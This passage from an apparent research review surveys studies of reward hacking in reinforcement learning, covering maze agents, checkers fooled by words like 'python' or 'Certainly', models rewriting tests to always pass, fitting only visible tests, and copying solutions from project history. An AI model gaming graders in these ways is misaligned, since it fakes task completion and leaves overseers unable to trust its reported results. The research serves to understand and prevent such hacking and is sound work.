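In all of these games, the reward supports the intended goal on the levels that distinguish it from the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable on these levels. They add that real reward functions may be wrong in just such corner cases, and leave that problem to future work. If the grader is faulty on these levels, the assumption fails, and any conclusion drawn from their theorems about that case is an inference they don't make themselves.

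Nothing in the proofs requires the true goal to be the one that the designers had in mind. It only has to be the one that the reward follows. On a coding task with a loophole in its tests, the reward follows grader satisfaction. Grader satisfaction therefore takes the place of the cheese, and intended task completion takes the place of the corner. The share of distinguishing levels is now roughly the disagreement rate q. (It is only roughly q because α compares the best possible policies, whereas q compares what the model could achieve at present.)

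With the roles exchanged, the first theorem shows that if q is no larger than ε, some policy does the intended task in every environment and still comes within ε of the highest possible average grade. At a q of 1%, a model that never exploits a faulty test loses at most one reward per hundred episodes on average. Christiano's condition, a perfect match between reward and task completion, is therefore necessary only if training requires the highest possible average grade.

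But the theorem only allows the intended task to survive training as the model's goal. It equally allows a model that works for the grade, and the rewards would not correct such a model. The slack helps the intended task only if the model learns that goal first, as the mouse evidently learned to seek the corner before the cheese. More training should reduce the slack, though perhaps slowly. In Cheese on a Dish, training for much longer made the ordinary method only slightly better at learning from rare deciding levels.

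The maze experiments show that a trained network can keep a goal that systematically earns it slightly less reward, at least for the length of those runs. The thresholds measured in the mazes can't be applied directly to language models. A mouse ignoring the cheese at an α of 1% doesn't show that a language model would ignore loopholes at a q of 1%, because the language model has already learned a great deal about tests and graders and is trained differently.

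The second theorem becomes a problem when regret is measured by the grade, because minimax-regret training would then produce a policy within ε of the best grade in every environment the adversary can choose, including every exploitable one. The adversary looks for environments where the model's grade falls short of the best possible grade. If the model works honestly and well, these are mainly environments with a loophole it hasn't used.

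Suppose a model passes all eight attempts at a sound task. On a second task, the tests are so badly written that honest work always fails, but two of eight attempts pass by using a trick. The practical estimate of regret is the highest reward so far minus the current average, which is 0 for the first task and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the second. The second task goes into the store, and training returns to it until every attempt passes using the trick. If no attempt had found the trick, the highest reward and the estimate would both be 0, and the weakness that hurt results in Keys and Chests would leave the loophole undiscovered. A method that used the highest possible reward, 1, instead of the highest so far would rank the task first immediately.

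A milder version of this can happen without an adversary. Tasks that the model always passes teach it nothing, so a developer might well drop them. Say a curriculum has 1,000 equally frequent tasks. The model has mastered 800 of them, and 10 of the other 200 are exploitable. Dropping the mastered tasks raises q from 1% to 5%, even though nobody has added a faulty test.

People could also use the same search to audit the environments, reading the tests of those with the highest regret before the model trains on them and repairing or removing the faulty ones. This would restore the reliable reward that the second theorem requires, but only if people recognise the loopholes.

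Even perfect minimax-regret training on faulty graders would not separate a reward-seeker from a model that does the task with exceptions, because both have the same regret in every training environment.

### What the agent learned first

When the slack allows either goal, the agent may keep the one it already has when the deciding levels arrive. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how far earlier training has this effect. Their agents saw small mazes as coloured images and moved through them towards an object with a certain colour and shape. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

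Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goal objects, made from three colours and four shapes. In a second stage, they trained eight copies of each agent, one on each red or black object, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in total. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to reach, and formed 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes per pair.

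When given two objects, the agents chose fairly consistently, even though they never faced such a choice during training. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in almost 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. The cross shape had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. Shape does not always matter more than colour in such networks, though. Koch and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star.

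Agents usually kept their first-stage preferences after the second stage. One agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses, but it still valued blue things and diamonds. The result was different if the two goals shared a feature. When an agent that already went for red objects was trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, and it came to value the cross shape much less than an agent that had learned the red cross from scratch.

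Brown and Young explain both effects with a small model they call latent policy gradients. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until the object's value reaches a target, and then stops. In the full model, some features also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another.

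The table below shows results from their equation for a simplified case in which all features are equally easy to learn, start at zero and do not affect each other, and the target is 1.

| Training | Red | Blue | Ring | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue ring, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
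| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After training on the red ring, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between the color and the shape, so the cross shape gains 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would have gained from scratch. This agent would prefer a blue ring to a blue cross, even though its latest training was on a cross. Reversing the stages reverses the preference. Brown and Young's agents also showed strong order effects, but only when the two goals shared a feature.

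To test the full model, the researchers added 190 agents whose mazes contained a second object that earned no reward. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared across all 298 agents. When fitted to the full set and scored on the same data, it correctly identified the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases. A version given only the last stage scored 77%. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 87%, so the agent's history mattered a good deal, but the order of events within it mattered only a little.

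A harder test was to fit the model only to agents trained in a single stage and then predict the agents trained in two. Its error was 0.19, where 0 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.26 for the version given only the last stage and 0.38 for a uniform guess.

If something similar holds for completing the intended task and satisfying the grader, a model that first learns to complete intended tasks in sound environments would already earn nearly full reward when it reaches less reliable ones. Switching to satisfying the grader would then gain it little, except on exploitable tasks. A model that started in environments with many loopholes might keep trying to satisfy the grader through a long stretch of sound tasks, because doing so loses no reward on them. That would be a reason for developers to put the most reliable environments first.

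One weakness of the comparison is that, for the 108 agents with no second object, the old goal object was absent from the second stage unless both stages used the same one. The agents could not lose reward by pursuing an absent object, so nothing lowered its value, whereas honest work does lose reward on exploitable tests. In Brown and Young's equations, an unrewarded object in the maze during training loses value, and it loses more if the agent chooses it often. An early habit of honest work could wear away in the same way on tasks where it fails. The loss can also slow as the agent chooses the old object less often, so a preference might weaken without disappearing.

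Nobody has measured how quickly this would happen over a long curriculum. Brown and Young trained each agent once, with one kind of network and at most two stages. Their networks also started from random values, so they had no earlier preferences that could interfere with the first stage. A language model has already been trained on a large amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins, including many descriptions of people doing honest work and of people gaming tests.

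## An arithmetic checker that can be fooled by a word

In the maze games, the reward was always right. Egashira and colleagues, whose "python" checker was mentioned earlier, studied the effect of a faulty grader by planting mistakes in a checker and training language models against it.

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could generate as many problems as the researchers wanted. Because a computer can easily work out the true answers, the researchers could train the model on the faulty checker's grades and separately record whether its answers were right.

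The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Each update used 64 new problems with four attempts at each, and a full run had 500 updates. They set the difficulty so that each model got about 20% of its answers right at the start and reached about 90% when the checker made no mistakes. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer, and didn't mention a checker.

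### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues sort the runs by what happened to true accuracy:

- **Ideal:** the checker makes almost no mistakes, and accuracy climbs to its normal ceiling.
- **Delayed:** accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends up in about the same place.
- **Plateau:** accuracy improves, then levels off well below the ceiling.
- **Collapse:** accuracy falls, sometimes almost to zero.

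The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on 500 new problems of the same kind.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Faultless | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
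| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "Certainly" checker, the models learned to open with that word and then did the sum as usual, mostly correctly. Soon nearly every attempt contained the word, so all four attempts at a problem passed and every advantage was zero. This left the models with nothing to learn from, and their arithmetic stopped improving. The checker that accepted near misses caused a plateau in the same way, and by about the fiftieth update it was accepting almost every wrong answer.

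When the models used the word "python", they wrote a short Python program rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. They couldn't run the program, so they made up its output. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637. The checker accepted these answers too, so training replaced a method that was often right with one that almost never was.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector. After getting around the rule, both models improved at arithmetic, though much later than usual. The rule was arbitrary, but a model could satisfy it and still do the arithmetic.

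The disagreement rate q is extreme in all of these trigger runs. A model that always writes "Certainly" passes every problem, whereas honest work fails on many of them, so q starts close to 100% even if hardly any answers contain the word yet. The experiments show what can happen when almost every episode rewards something other than the task, but they don't show the smallest q at which behaviour changes.

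The results also provide little evidence about the models' goals, because the researchers tested the trained models only on more sums. On those, a model that has only picked up the habit of using the word that fools the checker would get the same grades as one that looks for whatever the grader wants.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues wanted to know in advance which words would do damage. They took OLMo before training, collected 10,240 of its answers, and graded them with the faultless checker. For any phrase, they could then work out what they call its conditional advantage:

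C = the average true advantage of the answers that contain the phrase.

C is positive if answers with the phrase are right more often than other answers to the same problems. The researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the answers, and did a separate training run for each phrase with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

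| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |

At the start of training, the checker's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that contain the phrase that fools it, which is roughly how often the model uses that phrase. This rate is about the same for "reason step by" and "to the result". But "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained with it ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "To the result" occurs naturally in correct working ("add 776.7711 to the result"), so a model that uses it more can still do the sum.

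Gupta and Joshi summarise the loss of accuracy as following a phrase's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Multiplying makes sense because the frequency determines how often an update can reinforce the phrase, and the conditional advantage measures what kind of work gets reinforced with it. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify", and only the first phrase caused a collapse. "Let me verify" was rare enough for correct answers without it to prevail, and the model stopped using it.

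The product is only a rough guide, since it is largest for "to the result", which ended with lower accuracy than "let me verify". Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them, which seems safer. A common phrase leads to collapse if it goes with bad work and to a plateau if it goes with good work. A rare phrase tends to die out if it goes with bad work, but it can still spread if it goes with good work.

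The researchers also halved the range of the checker that accepted near misses, so that it accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the original but produced worse results, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, but began to recover after about 100 updates and reached a middling level. When the trigger worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it at all, and training went almost as well as with a faultless checker.

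Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be the explanation if C is defined as above, because C depends on whether answers are truly right, not on how often the checker errs. A more plausible explanation is that two habits compete during training, solving the problem and writing "python". Suppose "python" answers are nearly always wrong and so get an average reward of about 0.5. Real attempts start at about 0.2 but improve quickly, and once their accuracy passes 0.5 they get more reward than the trick. If the trick averages 0.8, real attempts overtake it much later, after some of the damage is done. If the trick is always rewarded, they never overtake it. On this account, a model that learns the task fast enough can stop using an unreliable loophole.

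Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating between the faulty checker and the faultless one. Using the faultless checker on every tenth update was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second update. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checkers.

### Random errors shrink the signal

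Surprisingly, a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's accuracy by about three points, far less than the checker that could be fooled by one word. This is because the model can't learn a habit that exploits random errors. A short derivation shows what those errors do instead.

Suppose a share a of the attempts at a problem is correct. With ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ again standing for the rates of false positives and false negatives, the average reward over all attempts is

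a(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − a)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + aJ, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

The advantage is the reward minus this average:

- correct attempt: (1 − ρ⁻) − (ρ⁺ + aJ) = J(1 − a)
- wrong attempt: ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + aJ) = −Ja

A faultless checker would give 1 − a and −a. Random errors therefore multiply both advantages by J and, on average, do nothing else. Take a problem on which two of eight attempts are correct, with ρ⁺ at 0.1 and ρ⁻ at 0.2, so that J is 0.7. The average advantage of a correct attempt falls from 0.75 to 0.525, and that of a wrong one shrinks from −0.25 to −0.175. The update still points the same way, but it is 30% smaller. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, changes the factor slightly, from 0.70 to about 0.68 in this example.)

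In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used this result to build a mathematical model of a whole training run. In their model, if J is above zero, the AI's accuracy eventually reaches the same ceiling as with perfect grades. If J is zero, the AI learns nothing, and if J is negative, its accuracy falls until every answer is wrong. They checked this by training a small Qwen model to write programs with randomly corrupted test results, and accuracy switched from rising to falling as J fell below zero.

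Their model also implies that when several ways of reaching a correct answer earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over completely, because the updates reinforce it most often. This is relevant to what happens when q is zero.

If we treat trying to do the task and trying to get a good grade as two such ways of answering, then whichever was more common before training would come to dominate, even though neither earns better grades. Rad and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it may not hold for real networks. Their model gives each way of answering its own parameter, but in a real network two such similar motives would share most of their parameters, so reinforcing one would reinforce the other.

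*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models tolerate random grading errors. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the grade of every answer to a random share of them. With 40% of problems reversed, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard test set, compared with 75.9% after training on unaltered grades and about 5% before training. With 50% reversed, J is zero and training failed.

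Other models are more fragile. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with grades reversed on only 30% of questions, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's fragility to its weaker reasoning ability before reinforcement learning.

That explanation makes the Qwen result weaker evidence about grades. Lv and colleagues also ran an experiment that ignored the answers and rewarded the model for phrases such as "First, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2% before declining. If a reward that doesn't depend on the answer works almost as well, most of the improvement must come from abilities the model already had. The test problems may also have been in the Qwen models' training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a related model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the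 first 60% of each.

Freshly generated sums don't have this weakness, and the results on them suggest a more moderate conclusion. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers, at least within 500 updates. The theory predicts full recovery only if training continues for long enough, so a fixed budget can turn a delay into a permanent loss. The type of error also matters. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report them, a J of 0.3 gave a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean grades.

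### When reward rises and correctness falls

J is based on fixed error rates, but a model that learns to trigger false positives changes the checker's false positive rate during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) account for this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They divide a model's answers into three populations: correct answers, hacks, and rejected answers. A hack here is any wrong answer that the checker accepts, whether it is a trick or an honest mistake. For simplicity, they assume that the checker accepts every correct answer.

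Let A be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and let h be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. (They call this share q, which has another meaning here.) The average reward is A and the share of correct answers is A(1 − h). Over a short stretch of training, in which A changes by ΔA and h by Δh, the share of correct answers changes by about

(1 − h)ΔA − AΔh.

The first term is the gain from accepting more answers, and the second is the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being hacks. Reward rises while correctness falls if ΔA is positive and AΔh is larger than (1 − h)ΔA. For example, if acceptance goes from 60% to 80% while the hacked share goes from 30% to 50%, reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers drops from 42% to 40%.

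The harder matter is when h grows. For each population there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the logarithm of that population's probability. Call these directions s_C for correct answers, s_H for hacks and s_R for rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + h|s_H − s_C|² > 0.

The first term, leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. Learning to produce tidy, complete answers might have this effect if tidiness helps hacks more than it helps correct work. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with h, so hacking can reinforce itself.

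The condition is simpler when the model has just three parameters, one for each population, in an ordinary softmax. The leakage term is then −1 and the hack bias is 2h, so the hacked share grows only if h is above one half. The kind of accepted answer that is already more common comes to dominate, much as in the model by Rad and colleagues.

In more complex models, hacking can grow even when hacks start as a minority of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues trained a small artificial policy in which the populations shared features, and varied the initial share of accepted answers that were hacks. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

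The hacks can become more common without earning more than correct answers, since the checker gives both a reward of 1. Christiano's argument relies on satisfying the grader consistently earning more reward than doing the intended task. Here the hacks increase because they are already common, or because what the model learns from its correct answers also makes them more likely.

The researchers then tried a real but very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. It had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. They first trained the model to imitate a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, and then applied GRPO. On new prompts, the checker accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers,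 but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that a training run with hacks and one in which every accepted answer is correct can leave the same record of prompts, answers and grades, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart. Information from outside the record helps. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer the updates away from hacks, correctness reached 95.2%.

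### A few cheating examples before training

Moya and colleagues deliberately put many hacks into their model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a much smaller number can get in by accident.

Their task is based on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other contains the test. The model has to return both files, so instead of solving the puzzle it can change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The researchers separately check the solution against the original puzzle and count an answer as a hack if it passes the returned test but fails this check.

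They first trained eight models from the Qwen and Llama families with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles even though the loophole was always available.

Developers often begin by training a model to imitate examples from a stronger one, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues did this with the six models that had not hacked, using examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally tampered with the test. The researchers kept every example that passed, a common way to filter such data, so they kept the cheating too. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%) contained cheating.

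After this fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever hacked. But during reinforcement learning, two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked in 80% to 90% of attempts at the peak, and their true performance dropped. Two others hacked in fewer than 20% of attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B without the cheating examples, hacking stayed near zero and true performance ended higher than in any other version they tried. So the few cheating examples caused the change in that model, but similar models responded to them very differently.

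The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's examples, replaced the test with one that always passes. Both prompts told the model it would "only be rewarded if the test case passes". A model could take that sentence as the task itself, so the cheating doesn't clearly show whether the model was trying to satisfy the grader or following its instructions literally.

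Unlike the other studies here, this one also tested the models outside the task they were trained on. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval and showed them a few of the tests. Before any of the training, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 3% of its solutions that passed these visible tests. After the training, it cheated in 38%. It also cheated in a new way, tending to write answers that fitted only the visible tests. In one case it added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

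The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Khalifa and colleagues' claim that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The HumanEval prompt used the same two-file format and the same sentence about reward as the original puzzles. Another language model decided which solutions were cheating, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. Nobody tested the models on essays, advice or any other task without a test file, which might have shown whether they had learned a narrow habit or a goal.

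The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, with an instruction that told Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B how to use the loophole. Both models then hacked in nearly every training attempt. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the hacking almost entirely disappeared.

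## A wrong answer accepted on one question or on all of them

The word "python" fooled the checker built by Egashira and colleagues on every arithmetic problem, and the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained could rewrite the test on every puzzle. Other flaws affect only one task, such as the pandas tests that don't cover the option `into`. According to the invariance argument, a habit that earns reward in many environments is reinforced in all of them. If so, one flaw shared by many tasks should do more damage than a different flaw in each task.

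*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) kept the checker's error rate fixed and varied only the number of questions on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer.

### Sixty-four multiplication questions

The questions run from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and each answer is a two-digit string from 00 to 99. The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, with only about 100,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Because there are only 100 possible answers, the researchers could calculate the exact probability the model gave each answer to every question throughout training.

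For each question, the checker accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. That wrong answer can be different for every question, shared by groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 questions, or the same string, such as 97, for all 64.

In every version, the checker always accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each question, so its false positive rate is about 1%. The disagreement rate q is also about the same across versions, because every question has a wrong answer that always earns the reward, while honest attempts sometimes fail.

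Li and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a mixture of right answers, random answers and a few of the accepted wrong ones, after which it gave the right answer 44% of the time. Their main measure is the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is the wrong one, averaged over the questions. It started at 0.128. They then ran 400 updates of reinforcement learning with ten random seeds for each version.

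### Training as a filter

On one account of reinforcement learning, training only removes rejected answers, so it wouldn't change the hack fraction. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 10% of the time, and rejected answers the other 50%. After training, it would give the right answer 80% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 20% of the time. The ratio of right answers to accepted wrong ones is 4 to 1 before and after, so the hack fraction would depend only on the starting model.

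This is the ideal result of a common form of training, in which developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If k is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/k).

Both accepted answers have a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays at 4 to 1. When k is 0.5, the factor is about 7.4 and the three percentages become about 70, 18 and 12. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

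This result depends on the penalty. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always gives the same accepted answer earns the same reward as one that keeps the original mixture, so reward alone doesn't favor preserving the mixture. He argues that even with a small penalty, a real network that can't represent the filtered mixture exactly will tend to concentrate on a few accepted answers.

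In practice, training takes many small steps, often with little or no penalty. Li and colleagues therefore treat the filter as a baseline and study what moves the model away from it.

### How one question changes the answer to another

Some of the movement happens within a single question. When two answers earn the same reward, the more common one grows faster, much as in the model by Rad and colleagues. The number of questions that share the wrong answer doesn't change this effect.

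The rest of the movement occurs because a network uses the same parameters for all its questions. An update that makes 97 more likely as the answer to 3 × 4 can also make 97 more likely as the answer to 7 × 8.

Larger language models share parameters in the same way. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared the internal representations of different text samples in two models with about three billion parameters each. The average similarity between representations was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. Tomihari also proved that, if no two representations point in opposing directions, part of the update after a rewarded answer favours the same pieces of text in every other context.

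Penalties, like rewards, spread from one question to others. Let V be the share of attempts that the checker accepts, and suppose it is the same for every question. Since V is also the average reward, an attempt that answers 97 has an advantage of 1 − V on a question where the checker accepts 97, and −V on a question where the checker rejects it.

To find the total effect on 97, we give each question a weight. The weight is larger if the model often answers 97 there, because the update works on the answers that the model actually gives. It is also larger if an update on that question strongly affects the question we are interested in. Let W be the share of the total weight that falls on the questions where the checker accepts 97. The overall push on 97 is then proportional to

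W(1 − V) − (1 − W)V = W − V.

Training amplifies the wrong answer if W is larger than V and suppresses it if W is smaller. This condition leaves out the checker's overall error rate and the right answer's gain from being correct. Li and colleagues include that gain in their full formula, but it matters less as the number of questions grows.

### An error that grows and then shrinks

V usually rises during training, so the same wrong answer can gain probability at first and lose it later. In the version where 16 questions shared a wrong answer, those questions accounted for 68% of the starting model's total probability of giving it. The pass rate started at 0.475. The table below keeps W fixed at 0.68, which assumes that all the questions affect each other equally.

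| Pass rate V | Push from the 16 accepting questions | Push from the other 48 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 0.68 × 0.525 = +0.357 | −0.32 × 0.475 = −0.152 | +0.205 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 × 0.32 = +0.218 | −0.32 × 0.68 = −0.218 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 × 0.10 = +0.068 | −0.32 × 0.90 = −0.288 | −0.220 |

The wrong answer becomes more likely until the checker accepts 68% of attempts, then becomes less likely, even though the checker hasn't changed. This happens because, as the pass rate rises, an accepted answer scores less far above the average and a rejected one scores further below it.

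In the actual network the turning point would come later, because an update on one question affects that question much more than the others. Accounting for this raises W to 0.94 for an answer accepted on 16 questions. On the same basis, W is 0.65 for an answer accepted on only one question and 1 for an answer accepted on all 64, since no update ever pushes that answer down.

The condition indicates the direction of an effect but doesn't predict it exactly. Li and colleagues compared a more detailed version of the condition with the exact effect that questions had on each other early in training. It predicted the right direction for 93% of the averages over a group of questions, but for only 70% of individual questions. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

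### What happened in training

Li and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, without looking at the true answers. They took the smallest rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best. When every question had its own wrong answer, the average hack fraction fell from 0.128 to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the questions shared the same wrong answer, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%.

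The fall to 0.025 is solid, but the rise to 0.160 depends on one run. The ten runs in which all questions shared the wrong answer ended with hack fractions between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, slightly below the starting value, and without the run at 0.56 the mean would also be about 0.11. At this learning rate, sharing the wrong answer across all questions prevented the fall but did not reliably raise the hack fraction.

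Amplification became clear with larger steps and with other training methods. The table shows how much the hack fraction changed from its starting value. Adam adapts the step size for each parameter. The GRPO runs sampled eight attempts per question.

| Method and learning rate | Each question has its own wrong answer | All questions share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 (the usual choice) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
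| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient steps, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

In every row, the shared wrong answer did better than the unshared ones. Whether either kind gained or lost overall depended on the learning rate, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the difference between them than for the direction of change. A developer watching the reward would have had no warning, because the average reward for the shared answer was 1.000 at all three of Adam's larger rates in the table, even though the hack fraction barely moved at one of them and rose enormously at the other two.

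To check that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers trained a separate, initially identical copy of the network on each question. The number of questions that shared a wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 shared one, the hack fraction fell by 0.09 and accuracy reached 95.9%. The typical odds of the wrong answer against the right one were about 2.7 times lower in the single shared network than in these copies when one question accepted the wrong answer, and about eight times higher when all did.

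The starting model could also explain the earlier result, because in the main experiment Li and colleagues had taught it each wrong answer mainly on the questions where the checker would later accept it. They repeated the test with a starting model that gave one wrong answer about equally often on every question, and varied only the questions on which the checker accepted it. The shared network now suppressed this answer more than a model with separate parameters did, even when the checker accepted it on half of the questions. The condition explains this, because W was close to one half and the pass rate soon rose above it. When the checker accepted the answer on all the questions, the result was again unclear at the usual learning rate, but at the next higher rate the hack fraction rose by 0.439.

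A further experiment compared the effects of the error rate, which ranged from one to eight accepted wrong answers per question, and consistency, which ranged from 8 to 64 questions sharing a wrong answer. Consistency accounted for 43% of the variation in how the odds of wrong against right answers changed, and the error rate accounted for 12%. This doesn't show that a higher error rate is harmless, because the researchers kept the starting model's total probability of giving accepted wrong answers fixed, so each answer was rarer when there were more of them. In practice, a checker that makes more mistakes would probably also accept more of the mistakes that a model already makes.

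Another experiment added the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty worked as the filter predicts, but it did not help when each question had its own wrong answer. A strong penalty kept the hack fraction at its starting value instead of letting it fall, and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%.

### Two repairs that look equally good

Li and colleagues tested whether a developer who can fix only some of a grader's mistakes should start where there are the most. They had the grader accept two wrong answers on each question, one that was the same on all the questions and one that was different on each. They then compared removing the shared wrong answer with removing all the separate ones. Each repair eliminated 64 wrongly accepted pairs of question and answer, so the two would look equal in an audit that counts errors.

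At the usual learning rate, the model reached 98.7% accuracy after the shared answer was removed and 90.9% after the separate ones were, a gap of about 8 points. At the next higher rate, the gap was 38 points (uncertainty interval 22 to 55). A model with separate parameters for each question had a gap of 6 points, so parameter sharing explains most of the 38-point gap but perhaps none of the 8-point one.

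The average reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so the developer could not have used it to tell which repair was better. This fits the proof by Moya and colleagues that the record of prompts, answers and grades can look the same with and without hacks.

A developer's choice of which flaws to repair may matter with larger models too. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method for predicting, before training, when hacking will take over and which prompts contribute most to it. In training runs, acting on these predictions delayed the hacking.

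### One shared flaw or many unrelated ones

Real environments can share a flaw because developers build them in the same way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on an agent trained partly on coding tasks, notes that developers who build a software project with the reference fix already applied may leave behind files that reveal the solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that used such files in several families of coding environments. On one task a model retrieved the fix from the project's saved history, and on another it copied the missing code from a build folder. Looking for an existing copy of the solution worked on both tasks.

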